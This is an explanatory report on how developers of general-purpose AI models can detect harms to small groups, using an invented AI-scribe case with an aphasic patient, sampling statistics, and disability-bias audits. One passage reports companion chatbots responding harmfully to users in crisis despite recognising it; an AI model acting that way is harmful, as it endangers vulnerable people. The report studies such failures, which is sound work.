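# How developers of general-purpose AI models can learn about harms to small groups of people

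## How a harm can occur without the developer hearing of it

A general-purpose AI model is trained for many tasks and can be built into many different products. The large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude are the best-known examples. Some people use such a model directly, in its maker's own chatbot, but much of the use is indirect: another company builds the model into its software, and a hospital or a bank buys that software. This kind of use has grown quickly in medical note-taking, where programs called AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the notes. *Clinicians are using AI scribes, but what happens to your medical data?* (Cullen, 2026) cites a finding by the group Digital Rights Watch that more than 40% of Australian doctors now use one.

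This arrangement separates the company that could fix the model from the people harmed when it fails. The company will probably find out about a failure that affects everyone, because its own tests will reveal it or many customers will complain, but a failure that affects a few people in every ten thousand may not show up in tests or draw many complaints.

The *developer* is the company that trains the model and offers it to others. A *deployer* is a company or public body that builds the model into a product or uses it in its work. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which contains the AI Act's definitions, reserves "deployer" for the body that uses an AI system and calls the company that integrates the model a "downstream provider". For a scribe, the clinic is the deployer in that sense and the software firm is the downstream provider. This report calls both deployers because both stand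 between the developer and the patient.

The *user* is whoever operates the product, and an *affected person* is anyone its output affects, whether or not they use it. With a scribe, the doctor is the user and the patient is usually only an affected person, so the person with the most to lose usually has no account or feedback button with which to report a problem.

### An invented case

Suppose a 68-year-old man has had aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage, since a stroke four years ago. Words come to him slowly. He visits a clinic about his blood pressure, and the doctor asks whether he is taking his tablets. He says "yes, I take", pauses for six seconds to find the word, and finishes with "mornings".

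The clinic uses an AI scribe, whose maker sends the audio to a general-purpose model. The model returns a transcript with an extra sentence where the silence was: "I stopped them last month because of the dizziness." The scribe condenses the transcript into a note, which records that the patient stopped his medication after side effects. The doctor, who has eleven more people to see, reads the note over and signs it. Three months later, a different doctor reads the record, believes it and prescribes another drug.

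The man and his sentence are made up, but speech models do invent text. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) found invented phrases or sentences in roughly 1% of the transcripts it examined from Whisper, a speech model made by OpenAI, and found them more often when the speaker had aphasia. Whisper also reaches clinicians through other companies, as in the example. *OpenAI's transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024) reported that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a Whisper-based tool from a company called Nabla. OpenAI had warned against using Whisper in high-risk domains.

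Only the patient can be sure he never said the sentence, but he has to see the note first, and he may not know that software wrote it. In a poll commissioned in April 2026 by the English patient watchdog Healthwatch, nearly 90% of the 2,795 people who had had a medical appointment in the previous year were not aware of any AI scribe (*What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?*, 2026). Many of those appointments presumably had no scribe, so the figure doesn't show how many patients had one without being told. Even a patient who knows about the scribe may not know which company's it is. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, counts 27 different ones across the health service in England.

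Some patients catch errors in their records. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) describes a woman who did. Aphasia makes this harder. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) notes that it often impairs writing and typing as well as speech, so a written complaint often requires an ability that the stroke damaged. One person with a communication disability told Healthwatch that the AI-generated notes did not match what they had meant to say. The person also said that their GPs were either unaware of their communication needs or unwilling to meet them, although a therapist had written to the practice twice.

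The clinic has the note and knows that the man has aphasia, but it has no particular reason to doubt the note, which is fluent and describes something patients do all the time. The usual safeguard is the clinician's signature, but this relies heavily on the clinician to catch errors. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) put the same set of consultations through three commercial scribes, and 31.3% of the notes contained at least one failure that survived their checks.

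Suppose the man does complain, and the doctor agrees and corrects the record. The clinic then considers the matter closed. A similar thing happened to a patient who wrote to Healthwatch. The patient, a health professional, spotted a wrong diagnosis in a summary and eventually got it corrected, but was told it was a typo. A clinic that treats the error as a typo has no reason to report an AI product to anyone.

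The firm that makes the scribe knows which model it uses, but it may no longer have the recording. Nabla's tool erased the audio for what the company called data safety reasons, so nobody could compare the transcript with what the patient had said. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, told Burke and Schellmann, "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth." Even if the audio survived, someone would need a reason to listen to this consultation out of the millions the product has handled.

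The developer may not learn of the harm either. If it runs the model on its own servers, the audio and the false sentence both pass through them. But *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) notes that business customers expect confidentiality from whoever hosts the model, and some contracts forbid the developer to store the data at all. If the developer does look, it finds a request that completed normally and returned grammatical English. The log doesn't record that the speaker has aphasia or that a doctor later acted on the text. If the developer has published the model for anyone to download, as OpenAI did with Whisper, it may have no log at all.

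In this example, the developer may not hear of the harm even if nobody behaves badly. The patient knows the truth, the clinic knows that the patient has aphasia, and the developer, two companies away, can retrain the model. Stein and colleagues want governments to get these kinds of information linked, arguing that this doesn't happen by default.

A message that did get through might still be of little use. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) consulted developers while designing a common form for reporting AI problems. The developers said that to fix a fault they need to know the model, its version, the location, and the product or website through which the person reached the model. Even researchers looking for a version identifier, Fox and colleagues, could not get one for any of the three scribes they tested, so a busy clinic is unlikely to get one either.

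### Flaws and incidents

The clinic case involved both a flaw and an incident. A *flaw* is a condition or behaviour of a system that can lead to unwanted effects, whether or not it has harmed anyone yet. The model's tendency to fill long silences with text is a flaw, and it existed before the man came to the clinic. An *incident* is an event in which a system caused or contributed to harm. The false note and the changed prescription together make up an incident. Longpre and colleagues define the terms in much the same way, with "flaw" as the broadest category. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* similarly distinguishes an "AI incident", which involves actual harm, from an "AI hazard", which is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

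The distinction matters because it takes work to trace an incident that someone experienced to a flaw that a developer can repair. One bad note isn't enough to show whether the extra sentence came from the speech model or from the step that condensed the transcript, which may run on another company's model.

A model's flaws can also appear in systems that its developer does not run. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out that other speech models, including Distil-Whisper, learned from transcripts that Whisper produced, so they can have the same defects.

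The law mostly covers severe incidents. Under the EU's AI Act, an incident is "serious" only if it leads to something like death, serious harm to health or a breach of the laws that protect fundamental rights. A false line in a medical record that has so far led only to a change of tablets would probably not qualify, though a lawyer might argue that it breached fundamental-rights law.

### Who belongs to a small group

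A *small group* is a set of people who share one or more traits and make up so small a share of users or test items that averages hide what happens to them. Even a language's two million speakers can be a small group in this sense, because they can easily make up a tiny share of a global chatbot's traffic.

People with a rare disability are the obvious example. Koenecke and colleagues give 0.06% as the incidence of aphasia, while Mei and colleagues give it as the share of the population that has aphasia. These can't both be right, because incidence counts only new cases over a period and people live with aphasia for years. If 0.06% is the incidence, the group is several times larger than 0.06% of the population, though still small.

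Groups shrink quickly when they are defined by a combination of traits. The study by Koenecke and colleagues had 437 participants, a decent number for research on aphasia, but only 27 were African American and only 20 belonged to all other non-white groups together. The researchers merged those 20 into a single category to protect their privacy. That was a good reason, but it hid any patterns particular to, say, Hispanic speakers with aphasia.

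Other small groups, such as people who switch between two languages mid-sentence or people in a mental health crisis, don't look like demographic categories. Someone can be in crisis one night and not a week later, and no user profile will list that.

Somebody has already thought of each of these groups. A developer worried about people with aphasia can recruit some, or use existing recordings, and test the model on their speech, but it can't do this for a group nobody has thought of. Burke and Schellmann's sources said that invented text tends to appear amid pauses, background sounds or music, so the model may also fail people who talk with an oxygen machine humming beside them. Nobody has a dataset of such people, and no survey lists them as a category. To find them, someone has to start with the failures and look for what the people affected have in common.

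The two approaches can inform each other. Koenecke and colleagues began with a specific group and arrived at a cause, since longer stretches without speech went along with more invented text. They suggested that very elderly people and non-native speakers might therefore be at risk too. Neither age nor first language had a clear effect in their data, though they had not assembled the sample to look for one. Their suggestion is still a guess, but researchers can now test it.

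### Three kinds of harm

The first kind of harm occurs when a product works less well for some people than for most. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022), which sorts the harms described in 172 articles and frameworks, calls this quality-of-service harm. The man at the clinic suffered it. To notice it, someone needs to know what the right output would have been.

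Demeaning or prejudiced output is a separate kind of harm, which Shelby and colleagues call representational harm. Sometimes it is obvious from a single reply, as with a slur, but often it isn't. If a model summarises a job application and dwells on the applicant's wheelchair, the summary may look considerate until someone compares it with the summary of an otherwise identical application that doesn't mention a wheelchair. An invented sentence may also be insulting, so one flaw can produce both kinds of harm. Either kind can deprive someone of a job or a benefit, which Shelby and colleagues list separately as allocative harm.

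Some responses are dangerous to people in a vulnerable state but may be fine for nearly everyone else. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected health and financial advice from three leading models and had another AI model rate its safety on a seven-point scale. The advice scored 5, or "safe", when the judge had no information about the user. The same advice scored 3, or "somewhat unsafe", when the judge was also given the profile of a highly vulnerable user. The judge was not checked against human experts on any large scale, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. The gap did not close when the questions included the personal details that people said they would be likely to mention. If that holds up, a developer could read the whole conversation and still not see the danger.

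A model can recognise a person's condition and still respond harmfully, so checking only for recognition can miss the harm. In the tests reported in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), Grok 4.3 recognised a user's crisis 85% of the time, but 82.5% of its trials received five or more flags for harmful responses. For two other general-purpose models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the share of trials with that many flags was 16.7% and 10%.

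### Channels, and what to ask of them

A *channel* is a route by which information about a harm can reach the developer. Researchers or the developer can run an *audit*, a planned test of how a system treats certain people or cases. Charities and academics can survey the people concerned. The developer can search its *telemetry*, the data a product records about its use, such as chat logs and ratings. Deployers can pass on what they see. Single cases become known through incident databases, the press and the courts. Somebody can also pool many individual reports and look for a pattern.

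A channel's usefulness depends on whether it can detect the harm, whether it can measure the harm's *prevalence* (the share of people or conversations affected), and whether the findings reach someone who can change the model.

The man's complaint to his clinic passes the first test and fails the other two. It reveals a false sentence, but it can't show whether the error was a freak event or happens to one aphasia patient in twenty, and it goes no further than his doctor. The third test is stricter than it sounds because people other than the model's developer can make real repairs. The doctor can correct the note, and the scribe's maker can cut the silences out of the audio before the model receives it or switch to a different model. These repairs will help the clinic's next patient with aphasia, but every other product that runs on the same model will still have the flaw.

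## Why ordinary tests miss small groups

An ordinary test runs the model on a large collection of questions or recordings and reports the share it gets wrong. It tends to miss failures that affect a small group, partly because it contains few of the group's items and partly because nobody may know which items those are.

### Ten items in ten thousand

Suppose a developer draws 10,000 test items at random from what people send to the model, and 0.1% of them come from a particular group. The test will then contain about ten of the group's items, though chance could easily make it 4 or 16. Suppose also that the model fails this group 10% of the time and everyone else 1% of the time. The overall failure rate is

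0.999 × 1% + 0.001 × 10% = 1.009%

instead of 1%. That is about one extra failure on top of a hundred. The total would typically vary by about ten from one random draw to the next, so nobody would notice.

Even a developer who knows exactly which ten test items concern the group will miss a tenfold gap in failure rates about three times in four. If the model fails 10% of the time on such items, the chance that it gets all ten right is 0.9 to the power 10, or 35%. One failure wouldn't prove much, because a model with the ordinary 1% failure rate would fail at least one of the ten items about 10% of the time. Two failures would be real evidence, but a model with a 10% failure rate fails two or more only 26% of the time.

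When a test finds no failures, developers can still calculate how high the true failure rate could be. If the model fails a share *p* of the time, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate compatible with a clean result, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%. Solving for it gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), the exact formula in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*. For larger samples this is very close to 3/*n*, a shortcut statisticians call the "rule of three".

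With ten items the exact limit is 26% (the shortcut gives 30%), so a model that fails the group one time in four could still pass all ten. To lower the limit to 1%, the developer needs about 300 items from the group with no failures, which means drawing about 300,000 items at random. Medicine has the same problem with rare side effects. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists use the rule to calculate an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no trial participant had, including within age and gender subgroups.

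### How many items would be enough

Usually the developer wants to know whether the group fares worse than other people. The standard formula for the number of items needed from each of two groups is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real gap, called the test's *power*, at 80%. For rates of 1% and 2%, this gives 7.85 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 items per group. If the group supplies one item in a thousand, the developer has to draw about 2.3 million items at random to get them.

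| Failure rate for others | Failure rate for the group | Items needed from each | Random items needed if the group's share is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | about 100 | about 100,000 |
| 1% | 5% | about 280 | about 280,000 |
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 | about 2.3 million |
| 1% | 1.5% | about 7,700 | about 7.7 million |

The figures in the last column are somewhat too high, because the formula assumes two groups of equal size. A random sample that large would give everyone else's failure rate almost exactly, so about 1,200 items from the group would be enough to tell a 2% failure rate from a 1% one. Finding those 1,200 would still take 1.2 million random items, and somebody has to judge whether each answer is right.

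### Oversampling, and what it requires

The solution is *oversampling*, which means collecting more items from the small group than random sampling would. A developer worried about people with aphasia can collect 2,300 items from them and 2,300 from other people, for a total of 4,600 instead of the 2.3 million a random sample would need. If it also wants the overall failure rate, it can weight the two results by the groups' real shares. Koenecke and colleagues did something similar when they tested Whisper.

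The 2,300 items should come from many people, because a model that fails on one recording of a speaker tends to fail on that speaker's other recordings too. Suppose 23 people supply 100 recordings each, and the correlation between results on one person's recordings is a modest 0.1. The usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + 99 × 0.1, or 10.9, so the 2,300 recordings provide only as much information as about 210 independent ones.

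Test questions written from a shared template have the same problem. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models with paired test items, corrects for it. *Qistas* raised the number of pairs that test for one-sided refusals from 30 to 50, because 30 could reveal only flagrant cases. Even 50 pairs can reliably reveal a three-to-one imbalance in refusals only if the model treats the two items differently in 60% of the pairs. The protocol labels any category with fewer than 25 pairs "insufficient sample".

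Oversampling also requires somebody to name the group, find its members and record which items are theirs. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* says that medical test sets should specify the relevant subsets and include the data needed to identify them. Developers can't do this for a group nobody has thought of, such as the people with oxygen machines. The labels they already have may not help, because the cases where a model fails don't always match the information developers have recorded, as *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes of medical imaging.

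### Combining traits

Combining all the traits a developer records soon produces too many groups to test well. Ten yes-or-no traits make 1,024 (2¹⁰) complete combinations. *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness* (2022) uses this example to show why some groups will probably be almost absent from any dataset. Even if 10,000 test items were spread evenly, each combination would get only about ten.

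There are many more groups if one also counts those defined by only some of the traits, such as deaf women of any age. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (2018) gives a formula for the total, which is 59,048 for ten yes-or-no traits. In a study of clinical prediction models, *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), 75% of the groups defined by one trait were large enough for adequate statistical power, compared with 31.3% of those defined by two traits and none of those defined by three.

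Testing many groups also produces false alarms. Suppose a model fails each of 1,024 groups 1% of the time, and the developer runs ten test items for each group. About 98 groups will show at least one failure, which looks like a failure rate of 10% or more, and about four will show at least two. If the developer investigates the groups with the highest measured failure rates, it will spend its time on groups that have no special problem.

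The crudest remedy is to divide the 5% false-alarm risk by the number of tests. With 1,024 groups, telling 2% from 1% then requires about 7,100 items per group instead of about 2,300. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) describes a less strict remedy, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which allows some false alarms but limits their expected share among the groups it flags. The same problem also affects classifiers that search chat logs for rare conversations. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) correct for it in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* when they test incoming reports of harm.

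Better statistical methods can only partly solve this problem. *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (2023) proves that the number of samples needed to check the largest gap between groups grows at least in proportion to the number of groups. The paper's alternative method needs fewer samples but gives a weaker guarantee.

### Groups too small for any test

Some groups are so small that even the largest possible gap isn't statistically significant. Suppose a model rejects half of all job applicants but all four applicants from one group. Chance alone would produce this result one time in sixteen, or about 6%, so a test with the usual 5% threshold can't establish bias. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates where this boundary lies for groups of different sizes.

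Tests detect gaps much more reliably in larger groups. In simulations for *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), where the same gap was deliberately added to the data, a test confirmed it in about 9% of runs when the group had five members and about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends treating a group with an unconfirmed gap as unresolved, which seems right, since the alternative is to declare a group fairly treated because it is small. For such groups, it suggests using other evidence, such as how the system makes its decisions and which features it uses.

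*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) proposes a Bayesian test for very small groups. A Bayesian analysis starts from an assumption about which failure rates are plausible and updates it with the data. This can express the uncertainty more usefully, but it can't create information. If the analyst treats every failure rate as equally likely at the start, ten test items with no failures still leave a 5% chance that the true rate is above 24%. Assuming that the group resembles other groups would narrow the range, but the test was supposed to find out whether it does.

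A report of "no significant disparity" is therefore hard to interpret. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) points out that the same result can appear because there is no disparity, because the audit examined the wrong features, or because the group was too small. In a demonstration of the second possibility on synthetic data, the paper's tool for diagnosing the cause of a disparity identified none of 48 planted cases when run on the wrong columns, and it gave no sign of a problem.

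### Hidden stratification

A test can also miss a group that isn't labelled in the data. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* and called it *hidden stratification*. A label such as "lung cancer" covers several kinds of tumour that look different on a scan. If the data don't distinguish them, a model can do well on the common kinds and badly on a rare one, and its average score won't show the failure.

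One example is a model that detects hip fractures on X-rays. It found 98.1% of the 643 fractures in the test set. A radiologist then labelled the fractures by type, which showed that the model had found only 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures (breaks in the neck of the thigh bone) and 90% of the 38 fractures that were subtle in appearance. About seven of the roughly twelve fractures it missed were cervical, although cervical fractures made up only an eighth of the total.

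A model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays had an overall score of 0.87 on a measure called AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A radiologist who reviewed its mistakes noticed that many of the missed patients had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. When the team split the cases, the score was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without, who still needed a diagnosis. Four in five of the collapsed lungs in the test set already had a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated.

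A demographic breakdown might not have revealed this, because "patients without a drain" is not a demographic group. A developer would also be unlikely to think of this group in advance.

In a controlled experiment with everyday photographs, the researchers removed three quarters of the dolphin pictures from the training data. The model's accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%, while its accuracy on marine mammals as a whole fell only from 69% to 65%. So rarity in the training data can cause a failure as well as hide it. But in another X-ray dataset, the model did better on the small minority of images with metal implants than on the rest, presumably because metal is easy to see. Poor labels, subtle features and misleading cues like the drain also matter, so a developer can't find the groups at risk just by listing the smallest ones.

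### Badly served users leave

Test items drawn from current users have a further problem, which is that people who were badly served may no longer be among them. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled this. In each round some of a group's users stay, some leave and new ones arrive:

users next round = users now × share who stay + new arrivals

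As a model's errors for a group rise, a smaller share of that group keeps using it. The developer then retrains the model on data from the remaining users, and because training minimises the average error, the shrinking group counts for less and less.

Even without the retraining, this equation implies that the group in the first example will make up a smaller share of users than of newcomers. Suppose the share of users who leave in each round equals the failure rate, so that 10% of the group and 1% of everyone else leave. Each population settles at the number of new arrivals divided by the share who leave, so the group levels off at ten times its arrivals and everyone else at a hundred times theirs. A group that makes up 0.1% of newcomers ends up as 0.01% of users, and a random test of 10,000 items will contain about one of its items instead of ten.

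Retraining can make things much worse. In one simulation, Hashimoto and colleagues started with two groups of equal size that the model served about equally well. Random fluctuations gave one group slightly more errors, some of its members left, and the next model favoured the other group a little more. After 500 rounds of retraining, the data contained almost nothing from the first group.

The evidence from people is more limited. The researchers had 1,000 online workers retype tweets using an autocomplete system, then asked whether they would keep using it. Some workers got tweets in African-American English and others in Standard American English. The researchers fed the answers into a simulation and never observed anyone leaving. They also assume in their model that people are free to leave. That seems quite plausible for a consumer chatbot, but the patient at the clinic isn't the one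 using the scribe, and someone whose employer requires a tool can't easily drop it.

Hashimoto and colleagues also proposed a remedy that needs no group labels. Developers guess how small the smallest group might be, and the method uses that guess to train the model to do well on the worst-served part of the data. In the autocomplete simulation, this raised the share of the minority group who would stay from 70% to 85%. But the smaller the group, the more the method concentrates on a handful of the worst cases, which may be noise or bad data that someone fed the system.

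### Searching for failing groups without labels

Researchers have tried to automate what the radiologist did with the chest X-rays. The usual method, called *slice discovery*, converts each test item into a list of numbers so that similar items lie close together, then looks for clusters with many errors. A person inspects each cluster and tries to identify what its items have in common. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple version that came close to rediscovering the chest drains, which appeared in 84% of the images in the low-error cluster and 17% of those in the high-error cluster. It barely separated the X-rays with metal implants from the others. It also considered only clusters of more than 100 images, so it would have missed a group of ten.

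*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people draw the right conclusions from such clusters. Fifteen computer science students looked at groups of photographs on which an object-recognition model did badly, and described where it was failing. A description counted as correct if the model's accuracy on new photographs matching it was at least 20 percentage points below average. Of the descriptions that could be checked, 73% were correct when a tool called Domino had grouped the photographs, 49% when a tool called PlaneSpot had, and 35% when the groups were random selections of the model's errors. Only Domino's groups gave clearly better results than the random ones.

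The students' wrong descriptions were also hard to spot. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs in a cluster fitted a student's description, the description was correct 60% of the time, about the same as for the two tools' clusters in general. This is probably because the tools pick out the model's errors. A cluster of missed stop signs in the snow can look convincing even if the model recognised hundreds of other snowy stop signs that the tool left out. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) describes a method that retrieves all the items that fit a stated description. Developers could use it as a second step, to check the model's performance on the whole group.

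Johnson and colleagues had to discard 44 of the 180 descriptions because they couldn't find 15 matching photographs to check them against. For small groups, this matters more than the study's success rates, because even a correct guess about a rare group may be impossible to confirm with the data at hand.

Newer tools do better on standard tests. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) outperformed earlier methods at recovering known biases, but it needs a model that first predicts human-readable concepts, such as "dark skin", and then bases its answer on them. It also ranks very small clusters lower, which is a sensible precaution against noise but makes small groups harder to find. The standard tests are also narrow. According to *GH-ESD* (2025), they mostly involve classifying whole images and simple misleading correlations.

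Results for language models are mixed. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) tested whether automatic methods could find known weak spots of older models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, on exam and maths questions. A method that prompted a language model to describe the mistakes came close, but an established clustering method did not. The researchers wanted patterns worth teaching to users, so they looked for groups that accounted for a large share of all errors and in which the model was wrong at least a third of the time. The group in the first example would not have qualified, because it accounted for only one of about a hundred errors and had a failure rate of 10%.

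More recent systems work on a larger scale. *FailureScope* (2026) sorts 1,253 difficult tasks into about 25 clusters by which of 18 models fail on them, and *ProbeLLM* (2026) starts from existing benchmarks and generates new questions to find more failures. Both can show a developer what kinds of task its model is bad at, but they aren't built to show which people it serves badly, and benchmark questions seldom record who might be asking.

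Such a search could still find a group of people if their inputs look different. Recordings of many speakers with aphasia contain long silences, so with enough recordings a clustering method might group these speakers together even if no one had thought of aphasia. It is much less likely to find the vulnerable users in the study by Kempermann and colleagues, because their questions can look like anyone else's.

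## Controlled audits of how models treat disabled people

In most audits, researchers write or collect material about a particular group and compare how the model handles it with how it handles similar material that isn't about that group. Because they choose the items, they can include as many about the group as they need.

### The same question, with and without a disability

In a paired-prompt audit, researchers ask a model the same question twice, mentioning a disability in only one version. Since nothing else changes, any consistent difference between the answers must come from the mention.

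Panda, Agarwal and Patel (2025) used this design in *AccessEval* to test 21 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They started with 234 questions about education, finance, healthcare, hospitality, media and technology, such as "How do I plan for an emergency fund?" They then made a version of each question for each of nine types of disability, such as one asking how to plan for an emergency fund "as a person with Speech Impairments". This gave 2,106 pairs of original and modified questions.

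They scored each answer in three ways. To measure tone, they used VADER, a program that looks up words in a list of positive and negative terms. A classifier called Regard rated how favourably the answer portrayed people. Another language model, Qwen2.5-72B, graded the answer out of ten for relevance, completeness, accuracy and clarity. The table gives the share of pairs in which the answer to the disability question scored at least 5% worse than the answer to the plain question.

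| Disability named in the question | Lower quality | More negative tone | Less favourable portrayal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 48% | 60% | 56% |
| Neurological | 43% | 55% | 51% |
| Hearing | 42% | 67% | 61% |
| Mobility | 42% | 62% | 63% |
| Genetic and developmental | 41% | 51% | 54% |
| Mental health and behavioural | 37% | 44% | 47% |
| Learning | 37% | 49% | 59% |
| Vision | 37% | 52% | 61% |
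| Sensory and cognitive | 36% | 56% | 52% |

Panda and colleagues sometimes describe these figures as the size of the drop, writing for instance that answers about hearing impairments were over 67% more negative, but the figures only measure how often a drop occurred. Even if mentioning a disability had no effect on tone, the disability answer would be more negative in nearly half of the pairs by chance, because two answers rarely get exactly the same score. So the 67% for hearing probably reflects a real change, but the 44% for mental health may not. Asking each question twice without mentioning a disability would give a baseline for how often drops occur by chance.

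The average quality grade was significantly lower on the disability questions for all 21 models, so the effect is real, but it seems to be small in most cases. In a check on one model, Llama 3.1 8B, only 12% of pairs showed a drop of 20% or more. In a side experiment with the same model, the grades for three of the disabilities, averaged over the six subjects, were 7.9 for vision, 7.6 for hearing and 7.4 for speech. The three grades were almost equal on healthcare questions, but on technology questions they were 7.9, 7.4 and 6.8.

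Even a real drop in quality doesn't prove that a model treats disabled people worse, because the disability question is often harder. A model can list good tools for remote work from general knowledge, but listing good ones for deaf professionals also requires information about which tools have good captions. The tone scores have a similar problem, because an answer about hearing loss has to use the word "loss", which is likely to be scored as a negative term.

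The individual mistakes are more convincing than the averages because they are bad answers regardless of how the model answered the same question without a mention of disability. Llama 3.1 8B recommended Braille and screen readers, tools for blind people, in answers about hearing impairments. Another answer recommended a nonexistent credit card for people with mental health conditions.

Paired prompts work better when the disability should make no difference to the right answer, as in most hiring. If two job applications are identical except that one mentions a disability, and the model ranks that one lower, the difficulty of the question can't be the reason. *Who Gets Left Behind?* (Dash, Bangera and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies of hiring: Glazko and colleagues (2024) showed that language models that screen résumés may disadvantage disabled people, and Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025) found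 that models tended to give lower ranks to candidates who disclosed a disability.

### When nobody mentions a disability

Dash and colleagues tested how models answer when the user names no disability. They asked 17 models 35 general questions, such as how workplaces can become more accessible, and checked which of the same nine types of disability each answer covered. The best model, GPT-4.1, covered 64% of the types on average, and the worst covered 44%.

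Depending on the model, answers covered vision impairments 74–94% of the time, mobility impairments 71–89% and hearing impairments 60–86%. They covered mental health conditions 23–63% of the time, genetic and developmental disorders 14–43% and speech impairments 11–34%. GPT-4.1 also gave several concrete details about vision in 34% of its answers, but about speech in 3% and about mental health in none.

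Part of this may come from the researchers' limit of 512 tokens per answer, or roughly 400 words. That leaves little room to discuss nine types of disability, so the test partly measures what a model prioritizes. When the researchers told four of the models to cover all nine types where relevant, average coverage rose by only three to five percentage points, perhaps because the models ran out of room. Leaving a group out can also be reasonable, as when a short answer about park design skips speech impairments.

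Still, speech came last here and also had the most frequent drops in quality in *AccessEval*. The two audits share an author and a list of categories, so they aren't fully independent, but their methods differ enough to make the agreement informative. In *AccessEval*, naming a mental health condition lowered the quality of answers less often than naming most other disabilities did, but here models seldom brought up mental health unprompted. Someone with depression may therefore get a decent, relevant answer only if they mention it.

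The tests that developers use to measure progress can also leave out disabled people. In *Common Sense or Ableism?*, Halevy, Wenzel and colleagues (2026) examined 900 items from three popular tests of common sense. For one item, about what a light breakfast before work would avoid, the official answer is "full stomach". Someone with long COVID, which often affects digestion, might sensibly choose "indigestion", but that answer would count as wrong.

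Five of the authors labelled the items for autism, long COVID and vision impairments, disabilities that some of them have. They flagged an item if its official answer would be impossible or extremely unlikely for a person with the disability. On average across the three tests, at least one annotator with the relevant disability flagged 15.5% of the items. But the two annotators with each disability rarely agreed, and they never both flagged more than 2% of the items in a test. For vision impairments they agreed about as often as expected by chance, which Halevy and colleagues attribute to glasses correcting the annotators' sight in most situations. The study makes a good case that such items exist, but it doesn't reliably measure how common they are.

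The researchers also asked GPT-5 and two other models to find the items whose official answers would fail for a disabled person. The best result was a balanced accuracy of 59%, compared with 50% for guessing. No model could have scored very well, because the annotators disagreed on the labels.

### Models' judgements and disabled people's own

For *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (2025), Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha collected 200 comments, mostly from social media, and classed 175 of them as ableist, meaning prejudiced against disabled people. To compare models with people, they had four language models, 130 disabled people and 60 people without disabilities rate how toxic and how ableist the comments were on a ten-point scale.

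Disabled participants gave the ableist comments an average toxicity rating of 7.1, compared with 6.0 from participants without disabilities. The models' averages ranged from 5.3 for Gemini to 6.9 for Llama. Some of the largest gaps involved comments that sound kind. Disabled participants rated "You should consider it a gift, autism makes you smart" 9.7, while GPT-4 rated it 3.8.

Other ratings were too high. One comment explained that a common word for people with dwarfism is a slur. Disabled participants rated the comment 1.3 for ableism, but Claude rated it 6.6. A platform that relied on Claude's rating might delete a comment that defends disabled people.

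The participants were given definitions of toxicity and ableism but the models weren't, which may explain some of the differences. On average, only six or seven disabled people rated each comment, and they didn't necessarily have the disability it was about.

Another 40 disabled people read the models' explanations of why comments were ableist, and many found them generic or cold. One comment was that blind people can't have migraines that light makes worse. Claude replied that this showed a misunderstanding of disability, but didn't explain what the misunderstanding was. A disabled participant pointed out that many legally blind people still have some sight. Another participant called the models' explanations "condemnation with no explanation". The ratings alone would not have revealed this problem, since GPT-4's average ableism rating for the ableist comments was 7.7, close to the disabled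 participants' 7.2.

### Speech recognition and aphasia

Researchers need recordings to test how a model handles impaired speech, because a prompt that mentions a speech impairment can't reproduce how someone with that impairment talks. For their audit of Whisper, Koenecke and colleagues used nearly 40 hours of interviews from AphasiaBank, a research archive. They cut the interviews into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each, 5,335 from speakers with aphasia and 7,805 from a control group, and ran them through Whisper in April and May 2023.

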